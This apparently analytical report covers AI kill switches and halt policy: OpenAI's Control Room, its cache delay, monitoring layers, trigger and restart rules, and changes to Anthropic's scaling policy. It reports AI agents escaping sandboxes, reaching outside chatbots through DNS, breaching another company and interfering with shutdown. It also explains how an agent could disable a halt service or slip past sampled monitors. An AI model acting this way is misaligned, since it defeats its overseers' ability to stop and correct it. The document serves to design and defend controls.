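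A halt can be much more reliable if it depends on a few shared engine code paths instead of a separate stop function in each research program. Suppose 200 programs each have their own stop function, each with a 1% chance of being broken. If the faults are independent, the chance that all 200 work is only 13%. With three shared paths and the same 1% chance, it is 97%. A fault in a shared path affects many more jobs, but OpenAI can test three paths much more thoroughly than 200 functions.

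In a pipeline where agents write most of the research code, an agent could remove a stop function placed inside that code. A halt also should not depend on the model's compliance, because some models interfered with their own shutdown in 2025 tests, such as those described in Antena 3's *Cercetatorii susțin ca Chatgpt o3 a ocolit oprirea sa într-un test controlat*.

### Where the 35 seconds come from

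OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for up to 35 seconds after a stop instruction and attributes the delay to a cache, NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports. When an engine receives authorisation for a job, it stores that authorisation for a short time instead of checking again at every request. If somebody terminates the job in that time, the engine keeps using the stored authorisation until it expires.

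To see why a developer would accept this, suppose 1,000 jobs each use 20 engines, and each job sends five requests a second to each engine. Without a cache, Control Room would have to answer 100,000 checks a second. With one, each engine needs only one check per job each time the stored answer expires. The last column shows what happens if Control Room fails for ten seconds and the expiry times are spread evenly:

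| How long an engine stores the answer | Checks per second | Longest delay in stopping a job | Stored answers that expire during a ten-second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100,000 | Almost none | All authorisation stops at once |
| 1 second | 20,000 | 1 second | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 4,000 | 5 seconds | 100% |
| 35 seconds | 571 | 35 seconds | 29% |
| 5 minutes | 67 | 5 minutes | 3% |

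The job usually takes close to the longest possible time to stop, because it keeps going until the last of its 20 engines has stopped. A single engine stops after 17.5 seconds on average, but the last one stops after 33 seconds on average. If the job runs 1,000 agents and each acts every five seconds, they can take almost 7,000 actions in that time. This is enough to copy a great deal of data, though far less than they could copy in an hour.

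OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room could send each termination to the engines immediately instead of waiting for them to check. An engine that missed the message would keep running, so cached answers should still expire as a backup. If OpenAI instead removes the cache, even a one-second fault in Control Room will interrupt every job.

The 35 seconds also don't start until Control Room receives the instruction. When OpenAI trains or evaluates models at least as capable as Sol with tools, it expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In September 2026, a run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert. A faster cache helps most when a monitor can trigger the stop without waiting for a person.

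### What a fail-closed halt costs

If an engine can't reach Control Room, it refuses the request, whether the cause is a broken server or an attack. An agent that disabled Control Room would cut off model output to itself and every other job within seconds.

This protection is expensive. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 of them, and all the work that depends on it stops during that time. If that work uses 50,000 accelerators (the chips that run AI models) at $3 an hour each, the lost computing time costs about $108,000 a month. If the service worked only 99% of the time, it would be down for more than seven hours a month and the cost would be ten times as high.

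Many short failures waste more time than one long failure with the same total downtime. If jobs crash when an engine refuses them and take ten minutes to recover, each job loses 53 minutes to a single 43-minute failure but nearly eight hours to 43 one-minute failures. Researchers can avoid most of this by writing jobs that wait and try again. The jobs would then depend on the quality of the researchers' code, which OpenAI was trying to avoid, but a fault in that code would now waste time instead of preventing a halt.

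After a few outages, people will ask for exceptions, most obviously to let jobs continue when Control Room doesn't answer. Random failures would trigger this exception only 0.1% of the time, but an agent that could flood the service with requests or cut its network connection could choose when to trigger it. Disabling Control Room would then let the agent keep running instead of stopping it. Such an attack is plausible, since OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026.

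Developers may also be tempted to exempt particular jobs from a halt. The strongest requests will come from the teams with the largest training runs, because they lose the most from an interruption, and those runs often involve the most capable models. An exemption added during a failure is likely to outlast it, because removing it takes effort and brings no visible benefit. If a developer must allow exemptions, it should limit them to jobs that run no capable model and give each one an expiry date.

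### Redundancy and drills

A better answer to these requests is to make failures rarer. If Control Room ran as two independent copies, each available 99.9% of the time, both would be down at the same time for about 2.6 seconds a month.

Real copies often run the same code, so they are not fully independent. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes an example from before Control Room existed. A faulty code change reached a control cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also some production inference. The gpt-4.1-mini API had high error rates for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35, until engineers reversed the change. If two copies of a halt service shared one such 35-minute fault every three months, they would be down for an average of about 12 minutes a month, however many spare servers they had. The developer should therefore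 update one copy at a time and watch it before updating the next.

Extra copies can also make a halt incomplete. If a stop instruction reaches one copy just as its connection to the other fails, engines that check with the other copy will keep running the job. To prevent this, each copy has to refuse authorisation when it can't confirm that it has the latest list of terminated jobs. This reduces the availability that the extra copy was supposed to provide, but an interruption is better than a halt that stops only some of the engines.

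Drills test whether the halt works before anyone needs it. A developer can start a harmless job on each type of engine, terminate it and measure how long output continues. As with a model's clean trials, 299 successful drills in a row rule out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence, if failures are independent. At one automatic drill an hour, that takes less than two weeks. The drills should use real engines under normal load, since a stop that takes 35 seconds on a quiet test cluster may take longer on a busy one.

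The developer should also switch the halt service off at an agreed time, for longer than the cache lasts. Every engine should then refuse every request. Any job that still gets output is bypassing the service or has a forgotten exemption. Planned outages also give teams a reason to write jobs that recover well, and they disrupt research less than unplanned ones because researchers can schedule around them.

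### Engines outside the system

Control Room has no effect on an engine that doesn't check with it. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough accelerators can run the model with different software. A researcher might do this for convenience, or an agent might do it to finish a task after a refusal. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. According to CIOL, some of these checks are automated and agents carry out the rest, looking for unauthorised engines that could bypass or disable Control Room.

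This kind of search can find many bypasses but can't show that none are left. A useful check would compare the work the accelerators do with the work the authorised engines record. If a cluster was busy for 10,000 accelerator-hours and the engines and approved training programs account for 9,900, somebody should find out what used the other 100. A small model on a few chips could still use too little time to be noticed. A stronger protection would be to encrypt the stored weights and give the keys only to approved software, so that an unapproved engine couldn't decrypt them.

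A stopped job might also get help from someone else's model. In the September incident, an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS queries, which computers send to look up internet addresses. Terminating a job's identifier doesn't stop a chatbot on another company's servers, and a script the agent left behind could keep sending it questions. Only the network controls can prevent this. The Insider, which covers this gap better than Control Room does, reports that OpenAI disconnected its models from the internet when it resumed training on 1 October.

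### What Control Room covers and what remains untested

Control Room covers OpenAI's internal research. Raj notes that the servers that run ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services are more centralised and already have their own way to take a model down. When OpenAI announced the system, the fail-closed rule applied to research on its frontier models, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research within days.

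No independent tests show how quickly the system works under different conditions, and OpenAI has not published an outside security assessment of possible bypasses. It also hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, CIOL reports. Those numbers would help other developers judge the system, since 1,000 stops would be much stronger evidence that it works than three. A high share of false alarms would suggest that researchers will soon want exceptions.

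OpenAI also has not shown that Control Room would have prevented the July and September incidents. It could have shortened the September run considerably, because the monitor had detected the problem but the run failed to stop. In July OpenAI was not monitoring the model, so there might have been nobody to send the stop instruction. The agents had also broken into shared infrastructure, and Control Room depends on the engines and network of similar infrastructure. The design is still a clear improvement on asking each job to stop itself, but the 35-second figure is so far OpenAI's own claim.

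### Stops built into hardware

A software halt fails if an agent takes control of the software that enforces it. Richard Ho, speaking as OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in a conference keynote that safety work in software assumes the hardware is secure and people can switch it off. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that he wanted kill switches built into AI clusters, sensors that detect abnormal behaviour, and protected areas in processors where an intruder can't change what runs.

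These are proposals, and Ho did not present a finished device. A data centre can cut the power to its machines, but this is a crude way to stop one job. If the job uses a tenth of each of 100 racks and other work fills the rest, cutting their power stops nine times as much other work. It also erases the memory that investigators would want to examine. Operators would probably hesitate to cut power over a doubtful alert, and doing so would not affect copies in another building.

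A more selective switch could sit in the accelerator. The chip might run only while it held a signed permission that expired every few minutes, much like the stored answers in an inference engine. An agent that controlled the engine could not extend the permission without the signing key. But the developer would face the same choice between a short delay and tolerance for failures, and either a fault in the permission service or a deliberate act by whoever held the key could stop every chip. Existing chips without the feature would need to be replaced or controlled in some other way.

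Hardware could also help outsiders check that a developer had stopped. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, looks at ways to verify what data centres are computing, as a treaty to pause AI training might require. David, a self-described non-expert, writes that these tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty signed today would therefore probably mean shutting down whole data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let the centres reopen for permitted uses.

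For now, a developer has to rely on software for selective stops and keep the power switch as a backup. The controls for that switch should be on a separate network, with no credentials that a research agent could reach. Staff should also practise using it on a rack that can be offline for an afternoon, because an untested switch may not work and staff may wait too long if they have never used it.

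## When to halt and what to require before restarting

A developer needs a rule for when to stop a run, because even a perfect switch does nothing until a person or a program triggers it. The developer also needs a rule for when to restart, because an idle training cluster is expensive and the pressure to resume begins almost at once.

### What happens when nobody is sure

Suppose a monitor reports at three in the morning that version 41 of the coding model may have reached the internet from its sandbox. What happens next depends on the developer's trigger rule:

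| Trigger rule | If the alert is true | If the alert is false | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop automatically on the alert | The run stops within seconds | Work stops until someone restarts it | The run stops |
| Stop unless a person clears the alert within 30 minutes | The run stops within 30 minutes, unless someone clears the alert by mistake | The run continues if staff clear the alert in time | The run stops after 30 minutes |
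| Stop only on a person's order | The run continues until someone is convinced | The run continues | The run continues |

Whether a run stops by default matters most when an engineer can't tell if an alert is real. If only a person can order a stop, the engineer has to justify interrupting expensive work and will often wait for more information. Stopping the run unless somebody clears the alert means the engineer has to justify letting it continue instead.

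The July attack on Hugging Face shows the risk of relying on a person to order a halt. On-call staff decided at the time that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

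### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI adopted in August for responding to concerning activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags such activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

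The rule therefore allows a run to continue for an hour after the system first surfaces the activity. In that hour, the 1,000 agents from the last section's example, each acting every five seconds, could take 720,000 actions. The rule also sets no limit on how long the system may take to detect the activity.

The teams also have to order the pause themselves. If nobody answers the alert, or the teams disagree, the run continues. It would be safer to use a timer that stops the run after 30 minutes unless a named person has cleared the alert and recorded why. OpenAI has since partly automated the decision. Its monitoring system can now stop a job through Control Room, depending on the details and severity, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*.

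Before July, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs. The August rule extended it to all training and evaluation with tools for Sol and the models above it, and to every use of Astra with tools. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI was also monitoring all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and most work with models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

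Monitoring adds about 20% to inference compute, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a year of monitoring uses as much compute as 73 days of the monitored inference, nearly three times the 25 days that OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted. The comparison is rough because a pause also holds up training and staff, but it shows that continuous monitoring doesn't save resources compared with pausing. Monitoring is still worthwhile, mainly because without it nobody knows when to pause.

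### The incident of 20 September

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* describes an incident in an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026. An agent was looking for information about a specific person and was allowed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tested its network restrictions, found a gap and reached a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot a simple question about France to check the connection, then 18 requests for help with its task.

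OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. The automatic stop did not trigger. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit.

If the alert came after the full 15 minutes, the agent's run lasted 165 minutes from the escape to the stop. The 150 minutes between alert and stop make up 91% of that, and if the alert came sooner, the share is even higher. The table shows how much time various improvements would have saved:

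| Change | When the run would have ended | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a 35-second switching delay to zero | After about 2 hours 44 minutes | 0.4% |
| Raise the alert in half the time | After about 2 hours 38 minutes | 5% |
| Stop 30 minutes after the alert | After 45 minutes | 73% |
| Stop automatically on the alert, with a 35-second delay | After about 16 minutes | 91% |

A faster switch alone would have made almost no difference, because the decision took nearly all the time. The automatic stop, which didn't trigger, may have made that decision harder. Staff who know that a system stops dangerous runs by itself can easily assume that a run it hasn't stopped is safe. They need to know that an automatic stop not triggering is not evidence of safety, and that the deadline applies either way.

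### Whether the rule covered this alert

The August rule almost certainly covered the run. It was a training run with a search tool, and OpenAI responded by pausing "all other" work of this kind for its most capable models, which suggests the model was one of them.

OpenAI described the 30-minute deadline for alerts about critical security boundaries, so whether it applied here depends on the alert's priority. Reaching the live internet from a sealed environment looks like a clear case of crossing such a boundary. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitor did detect it, but that didn't stop the run.

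If the alert had the highest priority, staff missed the deadline by two hours, and they could not have shown that the alert was false because it was true. If it had a lower priority, staff may have broken no rule, but the system underrated one of the events it exists to catch. A timer that stops the run automatically would prevent missed deadlines. A fixed list of events that always receive the highest priority, with outside network contact at the top, would prevent wrong ratings. Both take little effort, and a developer can adopt them without knowing which fault occurred.

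OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones, according to a state television report in the Beijing News' *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). That seems fair, because the agent asked a chatbot for help and did not attack anyone. But staff could not have known in the first half hour what the agent would do with its access, so a stop rule should depend on which boundary the model crossed, not on how much harm it has done so far.

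### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI also tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from July. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, Business Today reports.

With that much warning, staff could have taken as long to decide as they did in September and still stopped the agents more than 27 hours before the breach. But if they had again decided that the evaluation could continue, the alert would have made no difference. The replay tests only the monitor, not how staff respond, which was also part of the problem in July.

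It is also an easy test for the monitor. OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident, so good results here are weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack. Recorded agents also can't change their behaviour when a monitor is watching, as live ones might. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the result. The September alert is better evidence, because the monitor caught a new event during a real run.

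### Why most stops would be mistakes

Automatically stopping a job at every alert would mostly stop sound jobs, because real faults are rare and even a very good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs a day and one of them has a real fault. The monitor detects 99% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of sound jobs. On an average day, it produces 0.99 true alerts and about ten false ones, so about 10 of every 11 stops would be mistakes.

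The ratio gets much worse if faults are rarer. With one real fault every 100 days, the same monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change the ratio. Reducing false alarms to 0.01% of sound jobs would cut mistaken stops by 90%.

One way to do that is to have a second monitor check the first. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 2% of the true ones, then in the case with one fault a day about half of the remaining stops would be justified. OpenAI's system has several such layers. According to Diario TI, lightweight probes first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that means many false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can read the full history and run code, and for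 sensitive work another stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

Layers reduce false alarms only to the extent that each catches the others' mistakes, and a fault that the probes miss may never reach the later layers. OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. If an agent misbehaves in 45 separate pieces of traffic, each sampled independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. A single bad action has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, so random sampling is much better at catching persistent misbehaviour than a single serious act.

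People can also filter the alerts, as they do under the 30-minute rule. Suppose staff clear 95% of the false alarms in time and wrongly clear 5% of the true ones. With one fault a day, the developer gets one mistaken stop every two days and still catches 94% of faults. But if each of the 11 daily alerts takes three people 20 minutes, the rule uses 11 hours of staff time a day.

With one fault every 100 days, staff will have correctly dismissed about 1,000 alarms before one signals a real fault, and by then they may be clearing alerts out of habit. The developer can check this by planting test alerts that staff can't distinguish from real ones and counting how many they clear. If staff wrongly clear half of the test alerts, the deadline gives little protection.

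### Which stops should be automatic

Automatic stops can be worthwhile even when most of them are mistaken. Let q be the chance that an alert is true, c the harm a mistaken stop causes, and D the harm that an immediate stop prevents compared with waiting for a person. Stopping automatically is worthwhile if qD > (1 − q)c, which means D > c(1 − q)/q. When 10 of 11 alerts are false, D has to be more than ten times c.

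Suppose a mistaken stop leaves a job's accelerators idle for an hour, at $3 an hour each. An automatic stop then pays for itself if the delay would cause at least this much harm:

| Job | Cost of a mistaken stop | Harm needed with one fault a day | Harm needed with one fault every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on 100 accelerators | $300 | About $3,000 | About $300,000 |
| Training run on 50,000 accelerators | $150,000 | About $1.5 million | About $150 million |

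A breach of another company could easily cost more than $300,000, so a developer should stop small evaluations automatically even if almost every stop is a mistake. For a very large run, whether to stop automatically depends more on how reliable the alert is.

Some alerts are reliable enough that they should stop any run automatically. If a network log shows that a supposedly sealed sandbox received a reply from an outside address, the sandbox is not sealed. The run should stop even if the model did nothing wrong and an engineer opened the connection by mistake. When a monitor that reads a model's reasoning flags possible deception, it is much more likely to be wrong, so it makes more sense to set a deadline for a person to clear the alert.

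A developer can also automate only part of the stop. An alert would immediately cut off the job's tools and network and save the state of the run, and staff would then have 30 minutes to decide whether to stop the rest of the job. The model can't do much damage without tools, and a mistaken alert delays the job by at most half an hour. I think this should be the normal rule for research jobs, because it avoids both the half hour of unrestricted access that OpenAI's deadline allows and the need to restart everything after a false alarm.

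Only a few stops should depend entirely on a person's order. The clearest case is shutting down a public service that customers use for urgent work, because the shutdown itself could hurt people. Even there, a monitor can stop a single session. Research jobs should have automatic triggers, and anyone on the staff should also be able to order a stop.

### How OpenAI's halts ended

OpenAI halted parts of its work several times in 2026. It made the decisions itself each time, including the decisions to resume:

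| What it halted | Trigger | Duration | Before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model for long tasks | The model worked around its restrictions | Not stated in OpenAI's account | New tests, further training, a new monitor and a replay of past failures |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Hardened research environments, attacks on them by testers, and wider monitoring |
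| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to check the safeguards and the model's behaviour |
| Many workloads involving Astra or hacking | The finding that Astra might have Critical capabilities | Different for each workload | A move to an environment that meets a stricter security standard |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | The incident of 20 September | 11 days | Proof that the gap was closed, and more attacks by testers |

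OpenAI's model for long tasks was hard to contain because it was persistent. In one test, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post results to GitHub, although its instructions were to post only to Slack. After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It then replayed a small set of past situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

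"Considerably more" is too vague to serve as a pass mark, and the severity ratings seem too lenient. One case rated minor was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did nothing only because it timed out. If a restart rule treats an action as minor because it failed, the developer may resume with a model that will succeed next time.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it discovered the attack on Hugging Face. The new monitor covered internal use of one model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in evaluations that nobody monitored for misalignment. A fix should apply everywhere the same failure could happen, not just where staff first saw it.

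After the July attack, OpenAI first paused inference for its frontier models in every research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of the same response. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates that pause to late July, and OpenAI announced it on 18 August.

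OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Testing smaller runs first was sensible because a failure in one would do less damage, although a small run can't show a fault that appears only in a larger one. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the US administration about the delay to Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

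Anthropic also stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August. Halting evaluations creates a problem because a developer needs test results to show that it can safely resume. OpenAI dealt with this by moving its safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. A developer could prepare one such environment in advance and keep it separate, so that a halt elsewhere doesn't stop the tests needed to resume work.

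### The September restart

OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later widened the pause to all training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. Before restarting, the company said it would resume only once it had validated that the gap was closed and done additional red-teaming, meaning attacks by its own testers. Outsiders could therefore compare those conditions with what it did.

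OpenAI put blocks in two separate layers of its defences and limited web requests to approved sites. It resumed training on 1 October. IT之家 reports an 11-day pause, which matches the time from the incident to the restart. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after the incident, so some of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

The company also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). This was the cautious choice, because a penalty may teach a model either to stop escaping or to escape less visibly, and a developer can't easily tell which it has learned.

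Both of OpenAI's stated conditions for resuming training concern containment. Neither requires the company to show that the automatic stop now works or that staff would decide faster, although the failed stop and slow decisions account for most of the time the agent spent outside containment. OpenAI announced Control Room almost six weeks after training resumed. It may have repaired the automatic stop earlier, but it could have met its public conditions without doing so.

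Closing the gap may also leave the underlying tendency in place. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi had already criticised the restart of the model for long tasks on these grounds. He thinks that deploying a model, finding problems and fixing them can work if it reveals the underlying problem, but warns that fixing one marginal issue after another is like "sitting on a time bomb". The September incident partly supports him. Like the model for long tasks, the agent met an obstacle and looked for a way around its restrictions, even though OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening them. Fixing the earlier gaps had therefore not removed the tendency, though a single incident doesn't show that it is getting worse.

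### A restart rule written in advance

A developer that writes its restart conditions during a pause will be tempted to choose ones it can meet quickly. It should write most of them before anything goes wrong. If version 41 had escaped during a training run, the rule might be:

1. The halt covers version 41's run and every other job whose safety case relies on the assumption that failed.
2. Staff reproduce the escape in an isolated copy of the old environment, then show that the same attempt fails in the repaired one.
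3. They search the records of all jobs with similar access for other uses of the same gap.
4. Testers who did not build the repair attack it a fixed number of times without success.
5. Staff respond to an unannounced test alert, and the test job stops within the time limit.
6. Version 41 does not continue from its current state. The developer returns to a saved state from before the behaviour began, or drops the version.
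7. Small jobs restart first, under closer monitoring, and another escape halts everything again.
8. Named people confirm in writing that the developer has met each condition, and at least one of them has no responsibility for the training schedule.

Basing the scope of a halt on which assumptions failed avoids an argument about how bad the incident was. The September escape did little harm, but any other runs that relied on the same network restrictions had also lost part of their justification. The developer can find those runs quickly only if every safety case lists its assumptions in machine-searchable form.

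The search for other cases also matters. Kahn reports that, around the time of OpenAI's September report, the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If that is right, a developer that fixed only the gap it knew about could have restarted with another one still open.

The developer can calculate how many attacks to run in the same way as the number of clean trials, but the result holds only for attacks like those tested, and a more capable model may think of others. It helps to use strong models as attackers, as OpenAI does, but they may share blind spots with each other or with the people who built the defences.

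The restart conditions do not include a date. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner similarly said of the August pause that laboratories should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting for a fixed period. A minimum waiting time can still be useful because it removes the reward for rushing the tests, but a maximum would be a mistake because staff could restart an unsafe run by waiting for the limit to expire.

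Nobody can foresee every failure. Restart conditions written in January may not fit a fault discovered in September, and an overly rigid rule could keep safe work stopped for weeks over a test that no longer makes sense. The developer can allow for this by adding conditions specific to the incident within, say, two days of the halt, before it has any results from the repaired system. It can then tailor the tests to the fault without choosing them to fit results it has already seen.

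## Overrides, changed thresholds and outside checks

A developer can rewrite its restart conditions after an incident, even if it wrote them beforehand. Signing keys and separate servers stop a research agent from changing the gate, but they don't stop the executives in charge of it.

### Four ways to loosen a gate

Suppose version 41 deceives users in 3.4% of the test tasks, the ceiling is 3%, and the gate refuses it. A product team that wants the model anyway could ask for any of these:

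| What the developer does | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the verdict | A vice president promotes version 41 despite the refusal | This candidate |
| Changes the threshold | The ceiling rises to 3.5% | Every later candidate too |
| Adds an exemption | The ceiling no longer covers models for internal use | Every candidate that fits the exemption |
| Reclassifies the candidate | Version 41 becomes a "research preview", which the rule doesn't cover | Anything that someone can give the same label |

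An override does the least damage to the rule, because the log still shows the refusal and the name of whoever overrode it. If the developer raises the ceiling instead, the log shows an ordinary pass. Reclassification is the hardest to notice, because neither the rule nor the ceiling changes.

Overrides are more dangerous than they look. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are bad, and the gate rejects 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It rejects 26 candidates, 18 of them correctly. If managers override half of these rejections without being able to tell which are mistakes, they will on average approve four good candidates and nine bad ones. The number of bad candidates in use then rises from two to 11. An override therefore makes sense only if the approver has evidence that the gate lacked, such as proof that a test was broken.

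A gate with no override would probably be worse than one with an override. If a faulty test blocks an urgent security fix, staff will find another way to get it onto the production servers, and that way may leave no record.

### A procedure that leaves a record

Two named people should sign any single override, and at least one of them should have no responsibility for the release date. They should write down beforehand what the gate got wrong and what could happen if they are mistaken. The log entry should read "refused, then overridden", never "accepted". Otherwise, nobody can later work out how often the gate is wrong.

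The override should also expire. After 14 days, for example, the servers would return to version 37 unless version 41 had passed the gate. Expiry would not undo training on data that version 41 had generated, so version 41 should not help build version 42 until it passes the gate.

A looser threshold or a new exemption needs more caution than a one-time override because it lasts. The developer could publish the change and its reasons 30 days before it takes effect, so that staff and outsiders have time to object. Stricter rules can apply at once. An exemption also needs an end date, after which somebody has to argue for it again.

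A threshold change must not help a candidate already under review, or the developer is choosing a pass mark to fit a result it has seen. If the rule identifies candidates only by their hash, the team could get around it by withdrawing version 41, training it for a few more steps and submitting it under a new number, with a new hash. It is safer to apply the old threshold to every candidate from a training run that began before the change.

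To prevent reclassification, the developer can record each candidate's category before the first test and use the stricter category when two might fit. Similarly, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, according to its governance framework for California and the EU. The final decision still rests on "a holistic judgment", so this practice isn't a fixed rule.

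### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most important rule changed so far is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2025 version described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The first version, from September 2023, was more explicit. It committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it did not yet have the safeguards that its own safety levels required for its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger, and it was about as close as a large AI company has come to adopting a hard halt for its whole business.

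The pledge always had an exception, which grew broader over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could also loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a similar clause about competitors. When two companies each have such a clause, a lapse by one can allow the other to loosen its restrictions too.

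On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of the policy, which took effect the same day and dropped the pledge. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and controls against theft of the model's weights. It moved stronger measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. In place of the pledge, it now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

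The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation, once Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
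| It has strong evidence that all such competitors can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are as good |
| At least one competitor is close and careless | No commitment to delay |

The third row follows from the other two and may well be the usual case. Anthropic is in the second row only if it has strong evidence about every competitor near the frontier. If there were five such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have that evidence for all five only 17% of the time.

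"Highly capable" here means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Settling the argument over whether AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress therefore would not alone determine whether the company must stop. Crossing the threshold would bring the table into force and, if the public risk report omitted important information, require an outside review. Anthropic could still continue if a careless competitor was close behind.

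Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each risk report and the plans that depend on it. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a role in choosing directors, must also approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. This procedure includes named approvers and written reasons, but not a delay or an expiry date.

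### How the thresholds moved

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). The next version extended the interval to six months. The company said this would avoid rushed, low-quality tests, which is plausible, but three extra months seems more than a three-day delay required. The same version changed a threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of stricter safeguards.

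In May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the threats in question did not depend much on theft. The log contains no evidence that Anthropic made the change to let a particular model through. But outsiders can't rule that out, because there was no waiting period for changes and no rule against applying them to models already under review.

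The case closest to this report's subject came in 2026. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later version 3 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model. (It had already begun to publish reports on sabotage risk voluntarily, so the practical loss was smaller than it sounds.)

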